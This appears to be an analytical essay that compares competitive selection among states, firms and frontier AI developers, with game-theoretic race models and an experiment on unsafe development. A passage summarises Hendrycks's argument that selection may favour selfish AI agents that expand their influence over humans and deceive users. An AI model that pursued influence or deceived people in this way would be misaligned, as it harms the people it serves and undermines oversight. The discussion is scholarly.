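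A different defence holds that states rarely die because they have already adapted, just as few experienced climbers fall to their deaths because the danger has taught them to climb carefully. The defence is right that a low death rate can mean either that there is no danger or that everybody takes care. One can tell the two apart by watching what happens when the danger recedes. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who found that secure borders freed the leaders of weak states from having to defend them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army. If Zaire had been surviving by taking care, it would have kept its army strong. Its neglect suggests that the old pressure had mattered and that it had stopped.

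Realists have a stronger argument in deterrence, because a threat can discipline those who never suffer it, as speed cameras slow down drivers who have never been fined. Finland and Sweden stayed out of NATO, the Western military alliance, throughout the Cold War. Both applied to join within three months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although neither had lost territory and Ukraine itself survived. Great powers can also punish a government without eliminating the state. Fazal notes that when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 to keep it in the Warsaw Pact, it installed a friendlier regime and claimed no land. Neither episode would appear in a count of eliminated states.

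Wendt's argument therefore refutes the version of Waltz's theory in which competition works by eliminating unfit states, but not the version in which fear of conquest shapes how states behave. This second version applies to some states more than others. Finland shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, while St Kitts and Nevis has no such neighbour, and no realist has explained why its ministers should fear conquest. The second version also requires governments to judge the danger well, an assumption Waltz had hoped to avoid.

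### The norm against conquest in 2025 and 2026

The steep fall in violent state deaths after 1945 is a problem for any theory that traces selection to anarchy alone, because anarchy was the same before and after. Fazal attributes the fall to a norm against taking another state's territory by force. Woodrow Wilson promoted the norm after the First World War, the founders of the United Nations wrote it into the Charter, and the United States was both able and willing to enforce it. Conquest did not end completely, since North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975. But when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out.

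Realists can point to nuclear weapons, which Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, called the greatest change of its kind in modern history. He considered this a change in the states, not in the structure of the system. On either explanation, the severity of selection has depended largely on something outside his definition of structure. Growing trade may also have helped, by letting countries get one another's resources without the expense of invasion.

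Lemke's chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) casts doubt on how much the norm explains. It covers only the developing world, and finds that death became less likely after 1945 for territorial contenders but not for sovereign states, which the norm is supposed to protect. His wider definition of death may partly explain this, since it includes government collapse, which a ban on conquest does nothing to stop. If the result holds up, sovereign states became safer mainly in the developed world, and above all in Europe, where nuclear deterrence and American alliances were also strongest.

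Russia's attempt to take the whole of Ukraine was the most serious challenge to the norm against conquest in decades. In *Conquest Is Back* (RealClearWorld, 2025), Fazal described the norm as crumbling, though she called the attempt on an entire country an outlier. She was more worried that Russia would keep part of Ukraine and win recognition for it, which might tempt others. The legal scholars Ingrid Brunk and Monica Hakimi put more weight on the United States. They argue in *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* (Vanderbilt Law School) that American security commitments have upheld the ban, and that President Trump's threats against Canada and Denmark, among others, endanger it.

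Large conquests have waned since 1945, but small, targeted ones have persisted, as the political scientist Dan Altman shows in his book *Taking Territory* (announced in *Dan Altman*, Dickey Center, May 2026). A government that takes an island or a strip of borderland can often avoid a war. Such losses may hurt a state's rank or its rulers, but they rarely threaten its existence, so they add little to selection by elimination.

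Schultz thinks widespread conquest is the least likely outcome. He estimates that 80% of neighbouring pairs of states in 2025 had either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years earlier, and new disputes are very rare after two decades of peace. Only 24 pairs, about 7%, had an active dispute that had involved military force or threats within the previous twenty years. He still sees a danger, and cites an experiment in which Chinese respondents who had been thinking about the invasion of Ukraine were more likely to consider force against Taiwan morally justified. But a settled border gives both sides reasons to keep it, including trade and clear jurisdiction, that do not depend on the United States. Fazal expects states bordering great powers to face the highest risk if the norm against conquest fails.

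## How strongly markets select among firms

Firms close far more often than states disappear, so elimination could shape firms much more than it shapes states. But many firms close for reasons unrelated to the conduct in question.

### How many firms close, and what counts as closing

In Britain, 271,000 businesses closed in 2025, according to Business Quarter. This was the lowest closure rate since 2006, but still about 9.4% of the 2.89 million active businesses reported in *Active business count returns above 2019 level after two years of decline* (Ingham, 2026). The European Union's rate was 8.5% in 2023, according to official data reported by Euronews (2025).

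New businesses close much faster than old ones. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics followed the establishments (individual business premises) that opened in March 2013. A fifth closed within a year and almost half within five. Those that lasted five years then closed at about 7% a year. Establishments that opened in March 1994 were closing at about 4% a year by 2017, according to the Bureau's *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018). That is still about forty times Sharman's estimate of the rate at which states permanently disappear by force.

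Official agencies define closure differently. The Office for National Statistics counts a British business as dead once it has stopped trading and left the tax registers. The American establishment figures include branches that a surviving chain has shut. Under the definition in the US Census Bureau's *BDS FAQ*, a firm and all its establishments must cease operations, which excludes firms that disappear in a merger. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, excludes them too. Yet a firm bought by a rival is no longer independent, like an annexed state. Takeovers matter most among large companies. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 listed North American companies and found a half-life of about ten years. Mergers and acquisitions were the most common reason they disappeared.

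Many of the closures that agencies do count are not business failures. An owner may retire, take a job or wind up a company that has finished its only project. In England and Wales, only 116 of every 10,000 businesses went through a formal insolvency in 2025 (Tuersley 2026, *Business Insolvency Demography 2015 to 2025*). The counts of closures and insolvencies cover somewhat different businesses, but they suggest that closures outnumber insolvencies by about eight to one.

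| Businesses | What counts as exit | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| US establishments opened in 2013, first year | No longer operating | 20.4% |
| UK businesses, 2025 | Leaving the tax registers | 9.4% |
| EU businesses, 2023 | Closure, excluding mergers | 8.5% |
| US establishments opened in 2013, years 6–10 | No longer operating | 7.3% |
| US establishments opened in 1994, year to March 2017 | No longer operating | 4.1% |
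| Businesses in England and Wales, 2025 | Formal insolvency | 1.2% |

Circumstances also affect closure and survival rates. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus sees more new businesses than closures in 2023* (2025) gives closure rates of 27.5% for Estonia and 3.4% for Greece, a gap that is probably too large for better management alone to explain. Timing can matter as much as anything a founder does. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, first-year survival in the United States has ranged from 71.4% for establishments that opened in the South Atlantic states in 2008, during a financial crisis, to 84.6% for those that opened on the Pacific coast in 2021.

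Most of the businesses that close are also very small. In the first three months of 2025, about 3% of American establishments closed for good, but they had employed only about 0.6% of private-sector workers, according to figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026). In those months, establishments that shrank without closing shed more than four times as many jobs as those that closed, even if we count temporary closures among the latter. If we weight firms by size, as Rendall recommends for anyone interested in influence, competition has much more room to act by making firms grow or shrink than by closing them.

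### Penrose's and Winter's doubts

The economist Edith Penrose attacked the biological analogy in 1952, two years after Alchian's article. Animals produce more young than can survive, which keeps competition among them severe. In a passage that Rendall quotes, Penrose found nothing in the "reproductive processes of firms" to guarantee a similar surplus. People start firms because they expect to make money. If they see no opening, they stay out, so mediocre firms can survive for lack of challengers.

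Britain had 317,000 business births and 280,000 business deaths in 2024, but new firms are much more common in some industries than in others. The Office for National Statistics puts the birth rate in transport and storage at 15.6% and the death rate at 16.5%, while both are below 7% in finance and insurance. Somebody with a van can become a courier within days, whereas a new insurer needs capital and a licence. Penrose's objection is therefore weak for couriers and much stronger for industries that are expensive to enter.

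Sidney Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, examined Friedman's claim that selection leaves firms behaving as if they maximized profit. He pointed out that selection works only if firms have stable habits and successful firms expand. If the owner of the best bakery in town spends the profits on a boat instead of expanding, the bakery will not take customers from the others.

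In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Winter and Richard Nelson added that competition tests a firm's routines only under the conditions that occur. An airline's plan for a fuel shortage has no effect on its survival until there is a shortage. Firms that take precautions against rare disasters pay for them every year but may go decades without benefiting, and in that time they may lose ground to firms that don't take them.

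### Productivity, profit and growth

If markets selected strongly for efficiency, inefficient producers would be scarce. Chad Syverson found in 2004 that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, plants near the top of the productivity range produced almost twice as much from the same inputs as plants near the bottom. The less productive plants may eventually close, but there are always many of them.

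Inefficient plants can survive because survival depends on profit, which depends on price as well as efficiency. Most studies measure productivity by revenue, so a plant that charges high prices looks efficient. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, by Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson (2008), avoided this problem by using American census data that recorded physical quantities. The data covered 1977 to 1997 and eleven products that vary little between plants, such as ready-mixed concrete, white bread and block ice. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson could therefore measure how much each plant produced from its inputs, regardless of what it charged. They also estimated each plant's demand, meaning how much it could sell at a given price compared with others in its industry.

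Both efficiency and demand helped plants survive, but demand mattered more. A plant one standard deviation above average in demand was about five percentage points less likely to close by the next census five years later. The same advantage in physical productivity reduced that risk by only about one point. A concrete plant with no rival nearby can therefore outlast a more efficient one in a crowded city. More efficient plants also tended to charge lower prices, so earlier studies that measured efficiency by revenue understated its effect on survival.

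The link between efficiency and growth is weaker than Winter's second condition requires for strong selection. Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues found in *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010) that more productive French and Italian manufacturers were usually more profitable, but that neither productivity nor profitability predicted growth well. In 2015 Dosi and other colleagues extended the work to Germany, Britain and the United States. They found that productivity accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in growth, and that recent changes in a firm's productivity mattered more than its level. Industries became more productive mainly because firms improved, and less because better firms gained market share.

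These results are consistent with selection, because a trait can be nearly useless for predicting how one firm will do and still have a large effect on an industry. Suppose the more efficient half of several thousand firms grows two percentage points a year faster than the rest, while luck typically raises or lowers a firm's annual growth by twenty points. Efficiency then accounts for only about 0.25% of the variation in growth. But after 35 years the efficient firms' share of the market would have risen from half to two-thirds, because luck averages out over thousands of firms, though it would not over four.

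Some markets select strongly. Foster, Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan reported in 2006 that nearly all the growth in labour productivity in American retailing in the 1990s came from more productive stores opening as less productive ones closed. Many of the new stores belonged to national chains. But Ryan Decker and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that American businesses' employment had become less responsive to their productivity since the 1980s, though productive businesses still tended to grow faster. The strength of selection varies between industries and over time, so an estimate from one market is a poor guide to another.

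### Firms that their workers run

Worker-controlled firms are hard to reconcile with the view that markets eliminate every aim except profit. In 1992, Ben Craig and John Pencavel compared worker cooperatives with conventional plywood mills in the American Pacific Northwest. When business was bad, the cooperatives tended to cut pay, while the conventional mills were more likely to cut jobs and hours. Some of the cooperatives competed directly with ordinary firms for decades.

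Gabriel Burdín's *Are Worker-Managed Firms More Likely to Fail Than Conventional Enterprises?* (2014) compared the survival of worker-managed and conventional firms in Uruguay from 1997 to 2009. Excluding the smallest firms and adjusting for differences in tax, he found that worker-managed firms had a 29% lower risk of closing. This is hard to reconcile with the view that competition destroys firms with aims other than profit. It doesn't show that worker control would help firms in general, because the worker-managed firms that get started may have unusually committed members or favourable markets.

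Worker-managed firms are nevertheless rare, which the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis attributed largely to finance. Most workers have little wealth to offer as collateral, and putting their savings into the firm that also pays their wages is risky. A worker-managed firm may therefore find it harder to raise money than a conventional firm, even if it is just as efficient. In *Governing the Firm* (2003), Gregory Dow argued that investors can buy and sell capital, and with it control of a firm, while workers cannot separate their labour from themselves, so investors can organize and finance a firm more easily.

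If this is right, the main obstacle worker-managed firms face in the market is raising money, and exit statistics miss it because they don't count firms that couldn't raise enough to start.

### Oligopoly

Waltz conceded that selection works less well in an oligopoly, and the size of the firms is one reason. Spain's statistical office, INE, reports a 2023 death rate of 10.2% for the smallest class of businesses and 0.6% for the largest. A large firm can close a division, sell a building or borrow against its other products, while a café has only one location and perhaps two months' rent in the bank.

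Size does not prevent insolvency. In England and Wales, medium-sized businesses, with 50 to 249 employees, became insolvent almost twice as often as those with fewer than ten. But insolvency is less likely to end a large business than a small one. General Motors, for example, went bankrupt in 2009 and still makes cars. Tuersley reports that 40% of insolvencies among businesses with at least 100 employees were administrations, compared with 6% overall. In an administration, an outside specialist takes over and may keep the business running or sell it while it is still operating.

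High entry costs also protect established firms. American businesses tend to last longer in industries with stable demand and high entry barriers, such as utilities (Sherwood News, 2025). A poorly run firm in such an industry may have only two or three rivals, and its customers can switch only as fast as those rivals can expand.

Boeing illustrates all of these protections. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the model for 20 months in the United States. Boeing then lost money every year until 2024. A small manufacturer would have closed, but Boeing had a long list of orders, could raise billions from lenders and shareholders, and had only one rival of similar size, Airbus, which was already sold out for years ahead. Airbus did overtake it in deliveries. Boeing lost rank and wealth, much as Waltz expected of great powers, and it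 did so because it gave safety too little attention.

### Investors in place of customers

In Alchian's account, firms had to earn positive profits to survive. But a firm can survive without profits for as long as investors are willing to cover its losses. Amazon began in 1994 and made its first full-year profit in 2003. Uber began in 2009 and reported its first annual operating profit in 2023. In the years when sales did not cover costs, investors decided whether each company could continue. Customers still mattered, because investors watched how quickly sales were growing.

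Competition for investment selects for different traits than competition for customers. Customers respond to a product they can buy today, whereas investors must guess at profits many years away and so favor firms with signs of future success, such as growth, market share and a founder's reputation. WeWork, which rented out office space, reached a valuation of $47 billion in early 2019 on this basis and filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Patient investors can also sustain costly practices, such as safety work, that they expect to pay off later.

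Selection by investors can also be abrupt, because a company may depend on a handful of funders who follow the same news and respond to the same interest rates, while thousands of customers rarely change their minds at once. When these funders become pessimistic, good and bad firms can run out of money at the same time.

Lenders can even turn selection against healthy firms. In *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap (2008) examined Japanese banks that kept lending to hopeless borrowers to avoid admitting losses on their loans. Caballero and his colleagues estimated that about 30% of listed firms in the industries they studied received such support in the early 2000s. In industries with many of these firms, healthy firms invested less and created fewer jobs, because their failing rivals kept prices down and wages up.

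### From exit rates to selection on a trait

A firm's chance of closing limits how fast elimination can change an industry, but you can't tell from it whether the industry will change or in which direction. Suppose half the firms in an industry are careful, half are careless, and nobody enters. If both kinds close at 10% a year, most of the firms will be gone in ten years, but half of the survivors will still be careful. If careful firms close at 11% a year and careless ones at 9%, the share of careful firms falls to about 44% over the same period. If only careful firms close, at 4% a year, the industry's overall exit rate starts at just 2%, yet their share falls to 40% in ten years, so selection against careful firms is stronger even though far fewer firms close.

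New firms can offset the effect of selection. If a bad practice ruins restaurants within three years but every new owner starts with it, the practice will stay common. A researcher therefore has to compare the growth and survival of firms that have a trait with those of similar firms without it, and also check whether new firms have the trait.

Two studies have done something close to this for safety at work, with conflicting results. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable harm to employment, sales or survival. Mark Pagell and colleagues (2020), in *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization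 Survival*, followed more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years and found that those with safer workplaces were generally less likely to survive.

The Californian study is better evidence of cause because the inspected firms were chosen at random. But the improvement in safety was modest and the study covered only a few years, so it could have missed a small effect on survival. The Oregon study covers a much longer period and many more organizations, but busy, growing firms may both survive longer and have more accidents, which is difficult to adjust for fully. Even if workplace safety costs firms little, other kinds of safety may cost more. An employer pays for some of its workers' injuries through insurance premiums, lost working time and higher wages for dangerous jobs. It has less financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders who cannot make it pay.

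## The argument that competition selects against cautious AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They can harm people who never bought anything from them. A safety-conscious developer gives up speed, money or sales to reduce severe harm by more than the law and its customers require. For example, it might hold back a model for two months because the model could help somebody make a biological weapon, even though neither the law nor any customer demands the delay. Testing a chatbot because a bank won't buy it otherwise doesn't make a developer safety-conscious, since the customer requires the test.

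The argument that competition works against such companies has four premises:

1. Safety work costs money or delays products.
2. Customers, investors and skilled staff favour developers that move faster or charge less.
3. Most of the people an unsafe model might harm are not its buyers, so they cannot punish the developer by buying elsewhere.
4. Some developers are more cautious than others and stay that way.

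If all this is true, cautious developers will either lose ground to less cautious rivals, which would count as selection, or copy them to keep up, which would count as change within firms. Part of the argument holds even if caution doesn't last, because a developer whose caution is easily shaken can still give in to pressure.

### What caution costs

By definition, a safety-conscious developer gives something up, but the amount could be large or small. Much safety work also improves the product. Businesses prefer a model that follows instructions and invents fewer facts, so developers would do some of this work even if they cared only about sales.

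Testing whether a model could help with a weapon brings no such return. Its direct cost may still be modest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a team of testers costs far less. Delay is probably more expensive. The best systems improve significantly from month to month, so a model held back two months for testing may no longer be the best when it goes on sale.

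### Whether speed wins

Bengio and colleagues warn that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The warning is a reasonable inference from how competition works, but they say only that firms "may" face this disadvantage, and they don't estimate its size.

Customers may also pay for safety. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the lawyer Felstead (2025) accepts that developers have some profit motive to build safe AI if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation, though he thinks fierce competition may distort their calculation. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) go further, arguing in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes work cheap to produce, the human capacity to check it becomes scarce. They think companies that can certify what their systems do and insure customers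 against failures should have an advantage that rivals find hard to copy.

The same paper predicts that firms will find it profitable to deploy unchecked systems wherever checking costs too much. These predictions are compatible because customers can reward only the safety they can observe. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first AI products to sell widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds. A hospital will notice if a model recommends the wrong dose. It cannot easily find out how much the model would help a terrorist, and it has little reason to pay for a model that would help less. Customer demand for safety therefore encourages developers to make models reliable much more than it encourages them to prevent rare catastrophes, which are a safety-conscious developer's main concern.

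A lead over rivals can also give a developer time to be cautious. A developer that is six months ahead can spend three months on testing and still release first. This helps only the leader, and only while the lead lasts, but it means the most capable developer may be the one with the most time to be careful. Investors and staff who value caution for its own sake can help a cautious developer compete too. Some engineers may accept lower pay to work for a company they consider responsible, which would give it the kind of compensating advantage that worker-managed firms seem to have.

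### Who bears the harm

Markets give firms less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and Bengio and colleagues think many harms from AI are like this. Their example is a system that lets people create intimate images of others without consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the developer doesn't pay for. Economists call this a market failure, because the cost of making the product is lower than its full cost to society.

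Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in repeated anonymous rounds. The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. This partly supports the premise that the victims are outsiders, but users are customers, or work for customers, and can in principle switch developers. The experts also estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, within five years if organizations and governments carried on as usual. This estimate shows how seriously experts take the argument, but it is not independent evidence that the argument is right.

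Legal liability could make developers pay for harm to outsiders. If courts awarded full damages, a careless developer would lose in lawsuits what it saved on testing. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules so that reckless deployment does not outcompete safe growth. Negligence and contract law already apply to developers, but Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether such law suits AI, because a victim may be unable to trace the harm to a design choice, and because the developer shares responsibility with the application's builder, deployer and user. Liability also deters the largest disasters least, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. It therefore has no more financial reason to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster than one just large enough to bankrupt it.

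A large enough catastrophe would ruin the developer too, which seems to give it a selfish reason to be careful. Formal models of the race differ on whether that reason is strong enough.

### Whether caution lasts

Some developers have written caution into their founding documents. Felstead cites OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with and start assisting any project that shares its values, is safety-conscious and comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI here means systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Such documents can attract like-minded staff, who may keep a company cautious after its founders leave. But Felstead points out that developers are private companies with an incentive to gain market share, and it is easy for a company to make such a promise before it has to act on it.

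Caution may depend on a developer's position more than on its character, as Waltz thought German restraint did after 1945. If every company is careful only when it is ahead, caution is not a lasting trait, and the market cannot select against it. The public still would not benefit, because companies would cut their safety work whenever they fell behind.

Even lasting differences between developers might not decide which ones succeed. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the outcome could depend on a single event, such as a lucky technical breakthrough at a cautious company or a bad product at a careless one.

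### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety makes a related argument in which the competitors are AI systems instead of companies. He holds that natural selection operates on anything that competes and varies. Species that behave selfishly towards other species typically have an advantage, so AI agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans may persist better than other agents. As *The Selfish Machine* explains, Hendrycks expects AI development in a competitive economy to meet the conditions for natural selection.

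*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls traits selfish if they expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans, whether or not the AI has selfish feelings. For example, an AI might help people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand.

Selection among AI systems could happen inside a single company with no rivals, if its managers kept the versions that earned the most and dropped the rest. Competition could also drive out every cautious developer and still leave AI systems obedient, if obedience sold well. Selection among AI systems resembles dog breeding more than natural selection, since people choose which systems to copy, and breeders have produced tame animals. But breeders can select only for traits they can observe. A cautious developer might look harder for hidden faults and discard a profitable system that deceived its users. Markets that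 selected against cautious developers would therefore weaken one check on selection among AI systems.

### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model of a race between developers. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so safety slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

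A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

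*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or full safety if this exceeds 1. More teams, more enmity and a bigger reward for cutting corners (a smaller *μ*) all make the race more dangerous.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by enmity, so a longer lead makes the winner more cautious. At an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

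The table applies the paper's formulas to the case where *μ* = 1, in which dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
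| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody has measured enmity or *μ* for real companies, so the numbers can't be used as forecasts. But Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can add to the danger. In the model, teams that know nothing about capabilities are always the safest. Once a team knows its own capability, learning about its rivals' can either raise or lower the danger.

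The teams in this model all have the same preferences, and each cuts its safety because the others might cut theirs, so no cautious team falls behind a careless one. The model therefore supports the claim that competition makes developers less careful, but not that it eliminates the careful ones.

### Developers that copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) added imitation by modeling 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy those with higher payoffs. A safe developer gives up some of its payoff in every round. An unsafe one avoids this loss and, in the main example, moves 1.5 times as fast, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. A third type begins safely and then repeats its opponent's previous move.

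The outcome depends on how near the final prize is. If the prize is near and very large, speed and risk almost entirely determine the outcome. When all developers are unsafe, they reach the prize *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of a setback. They are better off all being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, this means a risk above 33%.

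Imitation favours safety only at a much higher risk. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one. Before allowing for speed and risk, the unsafe developer wins three times as much over the two matches, so safe conduct spreads only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1. At a speed of 1.5, the risk must exceed 78%. Between 33% and 78%, imitation spreads unsafe conduct even though all developers would do better if they were all safe.

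When the prize is far away, steady earnings matter more, so the risk of a setback that destroys them does more to deter unsafe development. At a 60% risk of such a setback, unsafe developers dominate if the prize is near, but safe and conditionally safe ones take over if it is distant. Developers who come to believe that a decisive breakthrough is close may therefore become less careful, even if nothing else has changed.

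Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm where the risk is below 33%, because unsafe development then benefits the developers as a group. They found similar results when the developers share setbacks. But their measure of welfare counts only the developers, and most of the concern about AI is about harm to bystanders. If bystanders suffer too, restraint becomes worthwhile at a lower risk.

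### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut safety even though a disaster is equally bad for all of them, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers may race however large the catastrophe is. A firm facing a risky and irreversible investment ordinarily does well to wait. But if a rival will deploy its system regardless, a firm that waits faces the same catastrophe and also gives up the prize, so a worse catastrophe doesn't make waiting more attractive.

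People often compare the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the comparison, arguing that advocates of racing overestimate its benefits and neglect the chance that it will provoke an opponent to race too. If an opponent would respond to restraint with restraint, racing may not be in anyone's interest.

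Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when firms that care only about profit would hold back. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, below the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the threshold, and the further it goes above, the more likely a disaster becomes. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

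Until then, a firm's profits rise by *α* for each unit of its own progress and fall by a smaller amount, *β*, for each unit of its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping level with the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs.

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the hazard is below this amount, the two firms are jointly better off racing despite the danger, and no equilibrium keeps them level with safety permanently. A firm that slows down alone gives up a larger amount, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival keeps advancing. When the hazard exceeds this larger amount, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing cannot be an equilibrium.

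Between the cutoffs, either outcome is possible. In one of their examples, *g* is ½, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. A leader that races from the start gets total discounted profits of 0.345 for each unit of its current profit flow, compared with 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing. If the firms were level and both paced themselves permanently, each would get 0.400. Neither gains by slowing down alone, but both would be better off if they slowed down together and expected it to last. This is a problem of trust, which firms can solve more easily than a prisoner's dilemma.

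The result depends on where the firms start. If capabilities are already far beyond the safety threshold, the leader races forever, since waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much. Faster safety research and greater patience both make restraint easier to sustain. A firm that paces itself in this model does so to protect its own profits, so it isn't safety-conscious as defined above. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about losses to society would find restraint easier.

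Fudenberg and Koh's model conflicts with *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* because the two differ on how much restraint achieves. In their model, a leader that pauses reduces the danger, at least until its rival catches up. If several rivals are equally advanced, one firm's pause achieves almost nothing, and the more pessimistic result becomes more plausible. Fudenberg and Koh include only two firms, fewer than there are at the real frontier.

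### Why hidden progress undermines restraint

Developers usually have models in-house that are more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. In their model, each firm limits its pace as long as its rival appears to do the same, and races permanently once it sees that the rival has not.

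The lag gives a firm time to cheat. If it secretly moves to full speed, it builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. The rival then races too but cannot close the gap, so the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster strikes. A longer lag creates a bigger lasting lead, and beyond some length the temptation to cheat is too strong.

The lag matters only when the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, restraint fails even with no lag, and once the hazard reaches 1, restraint holds however long the lag is. With the same values as before and a hazard that stays constant above the safety threshold, their formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but the second lag is about seven times the first. Secrecy therefore undermines restraint most when developers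 regard the danger as real but moderate.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. They suggest placing an evaluator inside the company, such as METR, an organization that tests AI models. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do, so knowing that a rival is close only increases the pressure. When firms can respond, information also exposes cheating. Real developers can change course, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to transparency, though news that a rival is close could still scare a developer into rushing.

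### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to incentives that models assume players respond to in a particular way. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose between a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5. An unsafe move also earned more points. It earned 2.4 if the rival played safe and 2 if the rival played unsafe, whereas a safe move earned 1 and 0.6 in the same cases. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

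Only the winner then risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner with a ceiling of 60% who chose unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30% risk.

The researchers recorded two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Players with a 90% ceiling were no safer than those with a 60% ceiling, choosing the unsafe move 56.4% of the time compared with 55.8%. A separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added a group with a 10% ceiling after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model had predicted. This group was somewhat less safe, choosing the unsafe move 64.0% of the time. The main regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

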